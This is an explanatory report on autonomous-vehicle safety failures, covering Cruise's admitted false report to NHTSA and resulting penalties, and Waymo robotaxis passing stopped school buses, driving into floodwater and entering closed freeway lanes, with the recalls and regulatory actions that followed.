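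In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission does not identify which employees intended to influence the investigation. Still, Cruise's admission to a criminal charge deserves more weight than a favourable finding in a review it commissioned.

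### The penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because it considered the car's behaviour a safety risk, and a better briefing would not have removed that reason. The other reason was its finding that Cruise had hindered its ability to assess the risk by not disclosing the pull-over.

The financial penalties all concerned the company's disclosures:

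- The CPUC accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024, and the commission approved a settlement of $112,500 that June.
- On 30 September 2024, NHTSA announced a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Cruise also had to submit regular reports on its operations and meet the agency every quarter. Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.
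- In November 2024, Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors suspended the case in return for the company's cooperation and annual reports. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* noted that officials gave Cruise credit for its prompt internal investigation.

These penalties came to about $2.1 million, but losing the driverless service did much more damage. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Vogt resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. The company resumed driving with human supervisors on 14 May 2024. On 10 December, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand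 the business. It planned to use Cruise's technology in driver assistance for its own cars.

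## Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires traffic to halt for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side while children get on or off. In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, though nobody was injured.

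Waymo traced some of the incidents to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses. It corrected the software in November and issued a recall in December. More incidents followed, including one in January 2026 in which a remote human gave the car a wrong answer.

### A feature meant to help buses

A robotaxi that holds up a bus or a fire engine is a nuisance at best, and Cruise had faced complaints about this in San Francisco. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had designed its software to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This was sensible, since a robotaxi should move if it is blocking a bus that needs to pull out. Waymo published no figures on the delays the design prevented.

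A school bus with its signals on calls for the opposite behaviour, because the car has to stay where it is until the lights go off and the arm folds back. Waymo's cars had both rules. On 20 August 2025 the company issued a software release that changed how its driverless cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, an encounter with a school bus could go wrong in five steps:

1. The car stopped for the bus, or began to stop.
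2. While it was yielding, the software predicted what the bus and other vehicles nearby were about to do.
3. From these predictions, it determined that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The priority-vehicle feature called for the car to get out of the way.
5. The software ranked this above staying stopped, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

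Waymo did not disclose how it had changed the predictions. The new software may have predicted too readily that a stopped bus was about to pull away, which would make a waiting car look like an obstacle. That prediction would be wrong for a bus with its signals on. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the bus will not move until its driver has closed the door and turned the signals off, so the car has no reason to move. An ambulance stuck behind the robotaxi would be a real conflict, but Waymo gave no such example.

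The priority-vehicle feature was in the cars before August, but according to Waymo it caused this behaviour only after the new release. The ranking in step 5 may therefore have been wrong for a long time without doing harm, because the old predictions seldom or never brought the two rules into conflict. The behaviour around school buses was an unintended result of a change elsewhere in the software.

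Waymo's fix reversed the ranking, so its cars now put staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on ahead of getting out of the way. This works even if the prediction is still wrong, much as the new map in Phoenix kept cars away from utility poles regardless of the poles' damage score. Waymo did not say whether it had also corrected the prediction. It mentioned other "enhancements" to its cars' behaviour around school buses but did not describe them.

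### From the first event to the recall

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in such events, identify the behaviour and develop a correction |
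| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to deploy the correction outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | This "hotfix" reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files its report with NHTSA |

Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions. Every affected car had the new software 15 days before the Safety Board decided on a recall, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. It did put the conflict between the two rules on the public record, 11 weeks after the first known event. Waymo left the cause field blank on the official form, but it explained much more in its description of the defect than it had in its filing on the Phoenix pole.

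Waymo reported that it had found the 22 September event through its own monitoring. On the same day, one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a school bus, and the local television station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of it that month. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped at first. It then turned across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the stop arm. The two descriptions may concern the same event, although the car "slowed to 5 mph" in Waymo's and stopped in NHTSA's.

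NHTSA opened its investigation, PE25013, on 17 October, based on that single media report. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about a complaint from Austin's school district. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), she asked whether Waymo had stopped operating at the times the district wanted, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for that fix. The Safety Board decided eight days later. The email may have prompted the recall, but Waymo had been studying the risk since 30 October, and the board's review included data on how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. Koopman asked why the first fix had come without a recall, a fair question because Waymo had considered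 the problem urgent enough in October to break its release schedule.

### Twelve citations and at least 25 incidents

People often confuse the 12 citations with the school districts' larger totals, which include every recorded case of a Waymo car illegally passing one of their buses, whatever the cause.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the recalled behaviour | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
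| Atlanta's school district | Waymo cars passing its buses | May to 11 November 2025 | 6 |
| Austin's school district | Waymo cars passing its buses | Start of the school year to 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin's school district | The same | Start of the school year to 1 December 2025 | 20 |
| Austin's school district | The same | Start of the school year to mid-January 2026 | 24 |

The two districts had counted 25 incidents between them by 20 November. Even if all 12 of Waymo's citations came from these two cities, 13 incidents remain that Waymo did not attribute to the priority-vehicle feature.

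Some of the 13 cases may have happened before the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six cases in Atlanta since May, more than three months before the release, but does not date them all. Any that happened before the release must have had another cause.

The videos also suggest more than one cause. The Atlanta videos show a Waymo car crossing a double yellow line at least three times to get around a bus, and slowing or briefly stopping before continuing in the other cases. This roughly fits Waymo's account. In Austin, FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* described several cars that kept accelerating past buses while students were getting on and off. Koopman, who watched many of the videos, objected that Waymo's explanation "simply does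 not match up" with them because many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down.

His objection is persuasive against the view that the recall explains all the incidents. It is weaker against the filing itself, because Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the behaviour it described. Waymo never publicly explained the others. Koopman speculated that a move to end-to-end machine learning might have made behaviour around school buses harder to correct, but Waymo has neither confirmed nor denied this.

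In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, the district's lawyers complained that five violations had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district that software updates were in place. But Waymo only began rolling out the hotfix that day and didn't finish until the 17th. A car that passed a bus in those 12 days could still have been running the old software, so the five violations are weak evidence that the hotfix failed and better evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early.

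### The risk to a child in front of the bus

Waymo argued in its recall filing that passing a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision, but that the car's sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions remained fully functional. This is true, but a car that passes a bus by mistake can still brake for a child only if it detects the child.

The stopping rule exists largely because of children whom an approaching driver cannot yet see. A bus hides a child who is walking across in front of it, and a robotaxi's sensors have much the same difficulty as human eyes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child runs out from in front of the bus at 3 metres per second, and that the car's path is 1.5 metres away. The child reaches it in half a second. A car passing at 20 mph (8.9 metres per second) covers about 4.5 metres in that time. If it is 4.5 metres away when the child comes into view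 and takes 0.2 seconds to begin braking at 1 g, it will still be travelling at

√(8.9² − 2 × 9.8 × 2.7) ≈ 5 metres per second,

or about 12 mph, when it reaches the child. With the same timing at 10 mph, it would stop about 30 centimetres short.

Waymo did not publish the speeds at which its cars passed the buses. The district's letter described one Austin case in which a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The car then continued through a crosswalk and a junction where all the other vehicles had stopped.

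### The wrong answer from Novi

On 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after the hotfix reached the whole fleet, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and then passed it for a different reason. The evidence comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that investigators may still revise.

At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms were out. The road has no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

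Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. Meanwhile, the Waymo car sent its remote assistance staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver went by in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo car. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

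In the incidents behind the recall, the software stopped for the school bus and then gave a higher priority to getting out of the way. On East Oltorf Street, it stopped because it could not determine whether the bus had active signals, and a person supplied the wrong label. The hotfix could not have helped there, because it only changed the ranking between the rule for stopping and the rule for getting out of the way. Once the car used the wrong label, the rule for stopping no longer applied.

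The car asked for help by design, much as Waymo's cars request confirmation checks at dark traffic lights, but the agent answered wrongly. The NTSB has not yet explained the error. The preliminary account does not cover what the agent could see on the screen, how long the agent had to answer, or whether the car's software could double-check the reply. On 3 December, NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but the answers were not due until 20 January.

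How far a car should trust such an answer depends on what its own sensors have detected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software gives a 50% probability that the signals are active, and that agents answer correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 2%.

If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the threshold from the braking formula is about 0.1%, and the car should keep waiting. A second "No" from another agent would lower the probability that the bus is loading to about 0.04%, which is low enough to proceed. This works only if the agents' errors are independent, and two people looking at the same blurred image might well both get it wrong.

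Waiting also causes little delay when the signals are active, since a bus usually moves off fairly soon. A school bus parked for the day with its lights off is more difficult, because it could hold up a waiting car indefinitely. This is presumably why the car sends the question at all.

Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, which gives some support to Waymo's argument that people often break this rule. But the driver behind the Waymo passed the bus only after the Waymo had moved off, and may have taken that as a sign that the road was clear.

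The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). The investigation also covers similar incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

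### Austin's request and Waymo's refusal

In its letter of 20 November 2025, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district wanted the suspension to last until Waymo had completed deeper software updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The suspension would have stopped the service for more than eight hours on a school day, including most of both rush hours. Atlanta's district also asked Waymo not to offer rides at pick-up and drop-off times, Education Week reported.

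Waymo refused. By 5 December, it had announced the recall and said it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district repeated its request in mid-January, after the count had reached 24, and told School Transportation News it was still exploring "any and all legal recourse available" (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*).

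The two sides did cooperate on the technical problem. Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to improve how its cars recognise their signals. Pickford said that up to then "the Waymos were not learning." The data collection suggests that Waymo thought its cars were partly failing to recognise the signals, although its recall filing had concerned only priorities.

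The district's figures show some improvement. Its letter gave an average of 1.5 violations a week, but from 20 November to mid-January the total rose from 19 to 24, or five in eight weeks. School holidays account for part of the drop, though probably not all. A Waymo spokesperson spoke of "material improvement", which is consistent with these numbers but falls well short of the guarantee the district had demanded.

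The districts had little power to pressure Waymo. Atlanta police mailed the company six notices, each with a $1,000 fine, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Georgia law does not clearly identify anyone as the driver of a driverless car. Under a policy that took effect in May 2025, Atlanta officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law write a report instead of a citation, because the courts cannot process citations for these cars.

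### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main defence was its overall safety record. It told NPR (*Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025) that its cars have 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR added that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

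That record does not answer the district's complaint, because a driver can be very safe in general and still handle one situation badly. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also made a claim about school buses specifically. He told KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025) that the November updates had improved performance around them "to a level better than human drivers". In January he told CBS News that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. He did not give the cars' failure rate or the human rate he was comparing it with.

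Koopman used Austin's figures to estimate violation rates for Waymo and for human drivers. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations for passing its buses, including 24 to Waymo. Waymo had about 200 cars in the city, so it had about 12 violations per 100 cars. Koopman estimated the rate for human drivers at about 1 per 100 and concluded that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse.

This comparison is too harsh, because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. Two million miles a week, divided among the 3,067 vehicles in the recall, is about 34,000 miles a year each. With NHTSA's earlier estimate of 2,000 vehicles, it would be 52,000. A typical American car covers roughly 12,000, so a gap of twelve to one per car shrinks to about three or four to one per mile. Even that is uncertain, since nobody has published how often either group encounters a loading bus. Most of the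 24 violations also happened before the hotfix had reached every car. The figures are evidence against Waymo's performance in the autumn of 2025, but they cannot show whether Peña was right about the updated software.

The district's police also reported that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Koopman took this as evidence that human drivers are "more trainable" than the robotaxis. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only about 1% of drivers receive a violation in a semester, most of those who did would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing from the fine.

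### Koopman's case for a narrower ODD

Koopman argued that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation, not just on average. He thought a company whose cars cannot meet this standard in some situation should remove that situation from the ODD until they can. He argued that Waymo should have recognised early on that it was including stopped school buses in its ODD and that its cars were handling them incorrectly.

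He suggested several ways to keep the cars away from loading buses:

- suspending service during school runs, as the district had asked
- avoiding bus routes or scheduled stops at the times when buses use them
- following the buses' positions, which a tracking app in Austin has provided since 2016
- treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its signals show
- putting human safety drivers in the cars near school buses

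Suspending service during set hours is the easiest of these to enforce, because it doesn't depend on the car recognising anything. It would also lose Waymo the most business, since it rules out every trip in those hours, including those that never come near a bus. The restriction could also make the roads less safe. A reader of Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* asked whether it was worth accepting cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they cause many fewer deaths and injuries overall. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, moving their passengers into human-driven cars for eight hours a day could do more harm than the school bus violations.

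That is a good argument against a long suspension, but a much weaker one against the narrower measures. If the cars treated every stopped school bus as loading, they could stay in service all day. They would also have waited on East Oltorf Street without sending anyone a question about the signals. They would wait needlessly near buses that had merely parked, and some would block traffic or need a person to reroute them. Waymo could have limited this by applying the rule only during school runs. It has not published whether it considered such a measure or, if it did, why it rejected it.

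Koopman's proposal is a workaround because it would not change the car's ability to read a bus's signals. It would have been the more cautious option, but Waymo preferred to keep operating while it improved the software.

### The recall query of November 2026

A year after the hotfix, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, gives the date as 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA also intends to identify what caused the later incidents.

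News reports of the query did not give the total number of incidents. If NHTSA's count includes the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the original behaviour, at least 13 other incidents must have happened after the remedy to make up a majority. Austin's count rose by only five between 20 November and mid-January, so in that case NHTSA must know of later incidents, incidents in other cities, or both.

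The query could show that the hotfix did not always correct the ranking, or that it worked as intended while the cars kept passing buses for other reasons, such as missed signals or wrong answers from remote agents. In the second case, the original remedy would have fixed the defect Waymo described but only part of the problem the school districts reported.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the later incidents could all have happened between the November 2025 remedy and March 2026. If the violations did stop in March, they stopped about four months after Waymo declared the remedy complete.

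Eight months without a citation is encouraging, especially in Austin, where cameras on the buses record passing vehicles. But schools were closed for more than two of those months, and a car that passes a bus without a camera is seldom cited. Waymo also did not say how many stopped buses its cars encountered in that time, which anyone judging whether the fix works would need to know. NHTSA has not announced a result.

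## Waymo, flooded roads and freeway construction zones

Waymo refused to suspend its service around Austin's school buses, but in 2026 it withdrew its cars from two other situations they handled badly. In April it restricted driving where higher-speed roads might flood, after a car drove into deep water in San Antonio, Texas. It also took its cars off freeways in May, and again in November, because they kept entering lanes closed for construction.

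Each withdrawal narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD). Waymo made these exclusions deliberately and described them as safety measures. The driving faults that led to them were defects, which Waymo reported to NHTSA.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek; nobody was hurt.

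The car had labelled the water more or less correctly, so the fault was in its response. Waymo left the cause field blank on the form and did not explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a puddle, because a slower car keeps its grip better and a sudden stop could cause a rear-end crash, but it is a poor one for a flood that can carry a car away, since the car still ends up in the water. A car braking at 0.4 g from 40 mph stops in about 41 metres, but Waymo did not report how far away the water was when the car detected it.

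The same day, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather-related controls to exclude more conditions in which a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. A map change can close a low-lying stretch of road to every car, while a weather control takes effect only when a forecast, an alert or live conditions trigger it. All 3,791 affected cars had the new restrictions by the end of the day, and four days later Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall.

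Neither measure changed how a car responds to water in front of it. Waymo called the restrictions an interim remedy and told NHTSA that it was developing a final one. NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" in its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy by the end of November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions a software update for the problem, but Waymo's filing lists only the maps and the operational controls.

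### The storm in Atlanta

Waymo cars still entered floodwater after the exclusion. On 20 May, exactly a month after the San Antonio incident, a storm hit Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. A weather station in the city measured 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). An empty Waymo car stalled on North Avenue in water up to its headlights.

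Rachael Knudsen, a videographer, was riding in another of the company's cars. Her employer described the journey in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car got stuck three times:

1. It tried to pull over for safety and turned into a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
2. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It stood there for five to ten minutes, then got out by itself.
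3. Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars got through more easily on the left. An agent reversed it out again.

The trip would normally have taken 20 minutes. It took two and a half hours, and a human driver from Uber finished it.

Knudsen's account suggests a different fault from the one in San Antonio. A car that enters a flood at normal speed has either missed the water or judged it to be shallow. In WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, said that water can scatter the light from a self-driving car's lasers and that these cars struggle to estimate the depth of a puddle. People also struggle to judge depth, and the storm submerged several human-driven cars too. But a human driver could have copied the cars getting through in the left lane.

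The church car park points to a problem with any exclusion that takes effect during a trip. A car that is outside its ODD has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. In a flood, it has to find somewhere dry to stop, so it still needs to be able to recognise water, even though the exclusion was supposed to make that ability less important.

Waymo defended itself by saying that the storm developed too fast. It told FOX 5 Atlanta (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*) that the empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own triggers could take effect. It told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that only one car had needed recovery and that the rain had delayed "a handful" of others.

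The explanation is plausible, but it also shows that the remedy works only if alerts arrive early enough. Suppose every car is carrying a passenger, each trip lasts 20 minutes, and Waymo accepts no new trips once an alert arrives. With 20 minutes' notice, every car finishes its trip before the water rises. With 10 minutes' notice, half of them are still on the road when it rises. If the alert comes after the water, as in Atlanta, the whole fleet is on the road. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main, which no forecast can predict.

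The recall also concerned only higher-speed roads. A church car park is not one, so not all of the Atlanta incidents count as failures of the remedy on its own terms. They are better evidence that Waymo had defined the hazard too narrowly.

Waymo responded with a much broader exclusion, and by late May it had suspended service for a period in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reported that service in San Antonio had been paused since late April. A city-wide suspension protects more cars than a ban on selected roads, but it still has to begin before the flooding.

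Waymo had more warning on 18 November. It said it had tracked a storm approaching the San Francisco Bay Area and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). Even so, one car temporarily blocked a flooded junction beside the Panhandle, a San Francisco park, and another sat disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported. If the first car stopped because it had detected the water, it did better than the one in San Antonio, although it held up traffic.

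### Closed lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo began offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Road crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have routed its cars around them.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six entries on 20 April and restricted freeway driving. The restrictions lasted until the company introduced "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of and response to freeway closures. Waymo did not give NHTSA more detail about these measures or say when it lifted the restrictions.

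On 18 May seven cars already on the freeway in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for active construction. Elliot Slade was probably in one of them, since he posted about his ride on 19 May. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces his post, which said the car had "blasted through cones". Slade later said that there had been construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

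The Phoenix measures evidently did not prevent this. Information about a planned closure helps a car choose another route or exit, but it is less useful once the car is driving beside a row of cones, unless it matches where the cones are that night. Waymo did not say whether it had known about the Bay Area closures in advance.

The company took its cars off freeways again on 19 May. On 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

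### Recognition and priority

Waymo told NHTSA that in the Bay Area its software had wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that does not recognise the zone treats the lane behind the cones as open. Wrong prioritisation could also make a car enter a closure it had recognised to avoid another hazard, such as a lorry drifting towards it, although Waymo did not name the hazards involved. The school bus recall involved a similar conflict between two rules.

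The two explanations can work together. Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that the next lane is closed, C_zone the penalty for entering a closed lane, and C_hazard the penalty for staying near the other hazard. A planner that minimises the expected penalty moves into the next lane when

p × C_zone < C_hazard.

Poor recognition makes p too low, and poor prioritisation makes C_zone too low in relation to C_hazard. With invented penalties, and C_hazard fixed at 50, the choices are:

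| Estimated probability that the lane is closed | Choice when C_zone is 100 | Choice when C_zone is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Stays out (90 > 50) | Stays out (450 > 50) |
| 30% | Enters (30 < 50) | Stays out (150 > 50) |
| 5% | Enters (5 < 50) | Enters (25 < 50) |

Raising the penalty corrects the decision in the middle row but not in the last row, where the software has almost entirely missed the closure. A car that is 30% sure of a closure will also sometimes be facing an open lane with a few stray cones, and the higher penalty will then keep it beside the lorry unnecessarily. Better recognition does not have this drawback. Waymo has not published its planner's formula, so the example only illustrates why the company might need to repair both faults.

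### The remedy of June 2026

Waymo's first version of the filing, which it submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, promised in general terms to improve performance around construction zones. The amended version of 2 July listed the parts of the remedy:

| Part of the remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Whether the car knows that the lane is closed |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards | Which danger the car avoids first |
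| Lower speed when the car may be in a zone | How it drives after a possible entry |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a zone | How it drives after a possible entry |
| Operational changes to identify planned zones and prevent entry | Where the car goes |
| More remote assistance after an entry | What help it gets |

Better recognition addresses the problem most directly, and the change of priority is a workaround similar to the fix for school buses. Three of the other parts matter only once the car is, or may be, inside the zone. Waymo was evidently preparing for some cars to keep entering the zones, which is sensible. Slowing from 65 to 35 mph cuts a car's stopping distance from about 108 metres to 31 when it brakes at 0.4 g, which could save a road worker's life even if the car should not have been there.

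Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June. It told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, but press reports put the return more than a month later. Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported it on 29 July. The next day, Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) described a return in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles after two months, while Barmann expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways "in the coming days".

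Waymo most likely resumed freeway driving on a small scale in June, perhaps without paying passengers or on only a few roads, and reopened the service to the public at the end of July. That would reconcile these dates, but Waymo has not confirmed it. The June date is also four days before the last car received the new software. Waymo could have sent only updated cars back to the freeways, but this isn't clear from the filing.

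### The incidents of autumn 2026

The remedy did not end the problem. Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police vehicles slow all the traffic behind them, usually to clear the road ahead. The car tried to pass the police vehicles and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, described footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to force it to slow down.

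A traffic break has no cones and no fixed location, so it cannot appear on a map of planned closures. The car has to infer from how the police are driving that it should stay behind them. Waymo's June remedy had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". If the car on Interstate 280 detected no such zone, the improvement may not have applied.

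On 11 November the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to ban its driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers and equipment present. The DMV noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

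Waymo also paused commercial freeway rides outside California on the same day, although the DMV has no authority there. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the company would continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. The pause affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which are five of Waymo's 13 operating areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

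Extending the pause beyond California was cautious, but it came late. In April and May, Waymo had responded within a day of the last incident. In November it kept its cars on freeways for six days after the closed-lane incidents near Burlingame, and three more occurred in that time.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo said the recalls were intended "to strengthen how the Waymo Driver navigates closed freeway lanes" and junctions where people direct traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had completed a software update for the junction problem on 6 November. Its only measure for the closed lanes was the ban on freeway driving, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a remedy.

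The public learned about much of this in stages. Slade's post drew attention to the May entries before Waymo filed its recall, and a video of the traffic break spread online days before the DMV announced its ban on 17 November. In its statement, the DMV named only the entries near Burlingame and the traffic break. The full count of 11 closed-lane incidents came out with the recall documents.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reported. The company provides more than half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Eleven incidents in that time is roughly one for every 260,000 trips. Most of those trips may never have gone near a freeway, let alone a closed lane, so the rate near closures could be higher, and a single closure can have many workers in it. Without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly, outsiders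 cannot tell whether the June software made entries less likely.

### How far exclusion can help

Excluding a situation that a car handles badly is normal practice. Every Level 4 system has an ODD, and a developer that finds a fault should be willing to shrink the ODD. Exclusion is also fast. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, but the construction-zone software took six weeks to reach the whole fleet after the May entries. During those weeks, the freeway ban protected road workers better than a hurried software update could have.

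How well an exclusion works depends on whether the car's software can locate the excluded situation. A ban on all freeways requires only a map, but avoiding planned closures requires accurate information about each site, and avoiding floods requires a warning before the water rises. Nobody can list in advance the lanes that police will close after a crash. The narrower exclusions restricted service less, but they failed for both flooded roads and freeway construction zones, and Waymo replaced them with broader ones.

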